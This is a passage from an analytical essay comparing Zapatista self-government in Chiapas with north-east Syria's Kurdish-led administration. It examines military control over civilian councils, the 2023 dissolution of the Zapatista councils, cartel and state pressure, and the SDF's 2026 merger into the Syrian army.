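Estrada Saavedra objects that the council made rules, collected taxes, carried out policy and judged disputes, so no separate body could check it. The Zapatistas and their rivals also recognised no common judge. In September 2003 Zapatistas at La Realidad detained a member of a rival farmers' organisation for selling a truck that wasn't his, and held him for almost six weeks. A faction of that organisation then seized two Zapatista supporters and held them for nine days. Strong groups could ignore the councils' summonses, while weaker ones found it wise to report their plans.

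People who had left the movement but still lived in its villages were in the worst position, because they could escape its power only by leaving home. Former Zapatistas at La Realidad said in 2004 that they needed the council's permission to receive visitors or hold a meeting. The council forbade them to accept solar panels or water pipes from the government, and they said it punished them more harshly than members.

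### What the army kept

The EZLN saw that it was a danger to the civilian bodies. When it set up the good-government councils in 2003, Marcos, writing as military commander, barred the municipal councils from using militiamen to govern. The EZLN also lifted its roadblocks and gave up its road tolls. Officers and members of the Clandestine Revolutionary Indigenous Committee, which leads the EZLN, were not supposed to hold civil office. The EZLN handed its relations with foreign donors over to the councils, but kept control of defence, dealings with the Mexican state and the movement's national campaigns.

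A year later Marcos admitted in the ALAI essay that commanders in some places were still taking decisions "that are not theirs to make", and that help for the councils "has sometimes turned into management, advice into orders". The leadership was less frank in its Sixth Declaration, reprinted in International Viewpoint's *Zapatistas* (2005), where it said it had given no orders in civil matters since August 2003, contrary to Marcos's account. The declaration argues that because an army is not democratic, the right order is "the democratic-political governing above, and the military obeying below".

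A former EZLN officer told Estrada Saavedra that the leadership chose the council's members first and then put the names to the villages for approval. He also said that senior officers ran the autonomous municipalities and that an unacknowledged "Vigilance Committee" approved projects before the council saw them. He is the only source for the claim about appointments, and he had left the movement. There is better evidence for the committee, because another researcher reported it at a 2004 seminar and Marcos himself mentions a team from the leadership that assisted each council. The accounts differ on whether it advised or decided. Either way, the council's fortnightly rotation would have increased the committee's influence, since the committee's members stayed on and knew the files.

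### Cutting the pyramid

In November 2023 Subcomandante Moisés, who had succeeded Marcos as spokesman, announced in *Fourth Part and First Approach Alert* that the movement had dissolved all its municipalities and its twelve good-government councils. He said the leadership had consulted every Zapatista village. The announcement discussed violence in Chiapas at length but did not say whether that was the reason for the dissolution, as PBS's *Mexico's Zapatista Indigenous rebel movement says it is dissolving its autonomous municipalities* pointed out.

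Moisés gave his reasons in *Tenth Part* (2023), an interview on the movement's own website, Enlace Zapatista. He called the main problem "the damn pyramid". Each level, he said, passed on only part of what it heard, so proposals reached the villages garbled and the villages' opinions never reached the top. Some officials had begun deciding matters by themselves, and the movement had punished others for mismanaging money. The villages had also failed to train enough successors. Charities pressed the councils to accept projects that nobody needed.

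This is unusually candid for a government that is abolishing itself. But Moisés's example of what was lost on the way down is guidance from the Clandestine Committee that the councils did not fully pass on. So by his own account, the army's leadership was at the top of the pyramid, and the reform did not dissolve that leadership. He says a pyramid may suit military purposes, but that "the government must be civil, not military".

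He had set out the new structure two days earlier, in Enlace Zapatista's *Ninth Part* (2023).

| Level | Until 2023 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Assembly and its officers | Thousands of local autonomous governments, under their assemblies |
| Region | A few dozen municipalities | Hundreds of collectives of local governments |
| Zone | 12 good-government councils | Assemblies of collectives, with no authority of their own |

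Each village now runs its own school and clinic, controls its money and handles relations with its non-Zapatista neighbours. Several villages form a collective when they need one, for example to run a vaccination campaign. The people who coordinate such work are not authorities, and the zone assemblies meet when the lower levels ask. The French historian Baschet writes in *The Reorganization of Zapatista Autonomy* that there are still three levels, but the balance between them has shifted considerably.

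The change should make the movement harder to capture. A cartel or an ambitious commander who controlled one of the old councils had influence over a whole zone, but would now have to win over hundreds of assemblies for the same influence. Moisés also says that the EZLN has reorganised so that villages can survive "even isolated from each other".

Now that the good-government councils are gone, people in conflict with their own village have less protection. One council used to describe its job as restraining communities that demanded an unjust punishment out of anger. A zone assembly can discuss such a case but cannot overrule the village. The EZLN's leadership is now the only permanent authority above the villages. Most of what outsiders know about the new bodies comes from the movement or from sympathisers such as Baschet, so it is hard to tell whether commanders now interfere less.

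In Schools for Chiapas' *The Commons, Structure Designed To Replace Capitalist System Which No Longer Works*, Moisés says that non-Zapatistas now work some of the land the movement took in 1994, "whereas before we were closed off". This may give the movement less power over members who want to leave, since a family could farm there without belonging.

### Cartels, a road and a school

Since 2021 the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels have fought over the smuggling routes from Guatemala, and in 2024 hundreds of villagers fled across the border. Moisés wrote in 2023 that criminal groups held or disputed several of the main towns, including San Cristóbal, and accused officials of working with the groups. Village assemblies and a lightly armed militia may keep a gang out of a village, but they cannot keep it off the roads villagers use to sell their coffee.

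The state also puts pressure on the communities in other ways. Governor Eduardo Ramírez, who took office in December 2024, has prioritized a highway between Palenque and San Cristóbal. According to a report from UNAM, Mexico's national university, he held what he called a public consultation in the Tzeltal town of Bachajón, with the stated aim of obtaining local approval for the road. unomásuno's *Capitán Marcos se queda en Chiapas para proteger comunidades ante violencia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Moisés threatened larger actions unless the authorities stopped the land seizures and attacks that he linked to the project. Marcos, now a captain, stayed behind to protect the villages while 1,551 Zapatistas travelled to Mexico City to meet mothers searching for missing relatives. The EZLN had accused all three levels of government of trying to prevent the meeting (Henríquez, *EZLN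 Says the Three Levels of Government Are Trying to Prevent It*). President Claudia Sheinbaum said that the government guaranteed the Zapatistas' freedom to demonstrate (Rojas Gómez, *EZLN's Freedom to Demonstrate Is Guaranteed, Sheinbaum Says*, 2026).

A complaint that the zone assemblies published on 8 October 2026 shows the new structure in use. It concerns La Culebra, a farming community near Ocosingo where Zapatistas are a minority. According to Enlace Zapatista's *Asamblea de Colectivos de Gobiernos Autónomos Zapatistas* (2026), the community's authorities jailed four Zapatistas on 21 September for refusing to enrol their children in the state school. The families use a Zapatista school. The assemblies blame a federal programme that gives schools more money if they have more pupils, and say that supporters of the governing party, Morena, made the arrests.

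The authorities fined each man 2,500 pesos, then another 2,500 for reporting the first fine to the Zapatista authorities of their zone. Sixteen women who had also spoken to the zone were fined 500 pesos each. Three community policemen spent twelve hours in jail for saying it was unjust. The fines totalled 48,450 pesos.

The zone assemblies could not overrule La Culebra. They published the names, the fines and the hours in jail, and approached another local organisation. Periódico Zócalo's *Organizaciones respaldan a zapatistas amenazados por defender su educación autónoma en Chiapas* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations and individuals in Mexico and abroad declared their support. Public scrutiny from a distance works only if the local authorities or the government care about the embarrassment.

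In 2004 a Zapatista majority at La Realidad decided which government benefits former Zapatistas could accept. In 2026 a majority in La Culebra is deciding which school Zapatista children attend. In both places the minority needed someone outside the village who could protect them from the majority.

### North-east Syria, 2012–2026

North-east Syria's institutions went further on paper than the Zapatistas', and the armed force behind them was far stronger. In 2012 Bashar al-Assad's troops withdrew from most of the country's Kurdish towns to fight rebels elsewhere, and the Democratic Union Party (PYD) and its militia took over. The party grew out of the PKK, the Kurdish movement that had fought the Turkish state since 1984. The PKK's imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, had abandoned the goal of a Kurdish state, partly because he had read the American writer Murray Bookchin, who wanted federations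 of town assemblies.

In north-east Syria, households formed communes, which sent delegates to councils for the neighbourhood, the district and the region. A man and a woman shared each leading post, and at least 40% of council members had to be women. These rules guaranteed women a place in offices that Zapatista villages had given almost entirely to men.

Other evidence suggests that the communes made few important decisions. They distributed subsidised fuel and bread, so residents had a material reason to take part. Human Rights Watch reported in 2014 that the party's forces had arrested political opponents without good cause and had fired on demonstrators in the town of Amuda in June 2013. The International Crisis Group found that people trained by the PKK held the decisive posts, whatever the official titles. The region elected communes and local councils in 2017 but never the parliament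 that was supposed to follow.

In 2015 the militia became the core of the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which the United States armed against the Islamic State group. The SDF came to hold about a quarter of Syria, including Arab cities and most of the oil. Assad fell in December 2024. In March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, to merge into the Syrian state, but the talks stalled. In January 2026 government forces took Raqqa and most of Deir ez-Zor within days as Arab fighters changed sides. Abdi signed another agreement that month, with American and French mediation.

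On 25 August, in the presidential palace in Damascus, Abdi announced the SDF's "dissolution as an independent military force" (The Jerusalem Post, *Kurdish-led SDF dissolves to integrate with Syrian army*). The Levant Files reported that he also dissolved the civilian administration and that SDF fighters had by then joined brigades of the national army (*Kurdish-Led SDF Formally Dissolves, Merges Into Syrian Army*, 2026). A Syrian official said in September that integration was nearly complete (Arab News, *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat*, 2026). Days before Abdi's announcement, Aldroubi reported that the constitution still did not include Kurdish rights (*SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*).

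### Who could refuse the soldiers

In both places a military commander announced the end of the civilian government. Moisés at least described years of discussion in the villages beforehand. Abdi was carrying out an agreement he had signed after losing most of his territory, and the region had never elected a parliament that could have rejected it.

Civilians had no formal way to dismiss the commanders in either case. The EZLN calls the communities its "supreme command" in Scoop's *Zapatistas*, but it has published no procedure by which an assembly could remove a subcomandante. The villages have a more practical check because the EZLN depends on them. They feed its fighters, supply its recruits and hide its leaders, and it has no oil or foreign army to replace their support. People have used this power by leaving. Estrada Saavedra noted constant desertions in the early 2000s, many by families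 tired of refusing government aid, and Sánchez Carrillo and Huacash Vázquez have studied whole autonomous governments that broke away from the movement.

The SDF needed civilians much less because it had American weapons, oil revenue and conscription. Its Arab fighters eventually left, but by then another army was advancing, and their departure helped bring down the SDF without making it govern better.

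The Kurdish-led administration arose when the Syrian state collapsed, and it survived under American protection. Turkey took territory from it in 2018 and 2019, when the United States did not stand in the way. The administration had no protector left once the United States was backing the government in Damascus.

The Mexican state never collapsed, and it could probably have defeated the EZLN at any time since 1994. It tried to arrest the leaders in February 1995, then passed a law suspending the warrants so that talks could continue. Paramilitaries killed 45 people at Acteal in December 1997, most of them women and children from a pacifist group that sympathised with the rebels. But open war would have brought protests at home and abroad, and the land to be gained was poor and remote, though the highway would make it more valuable.
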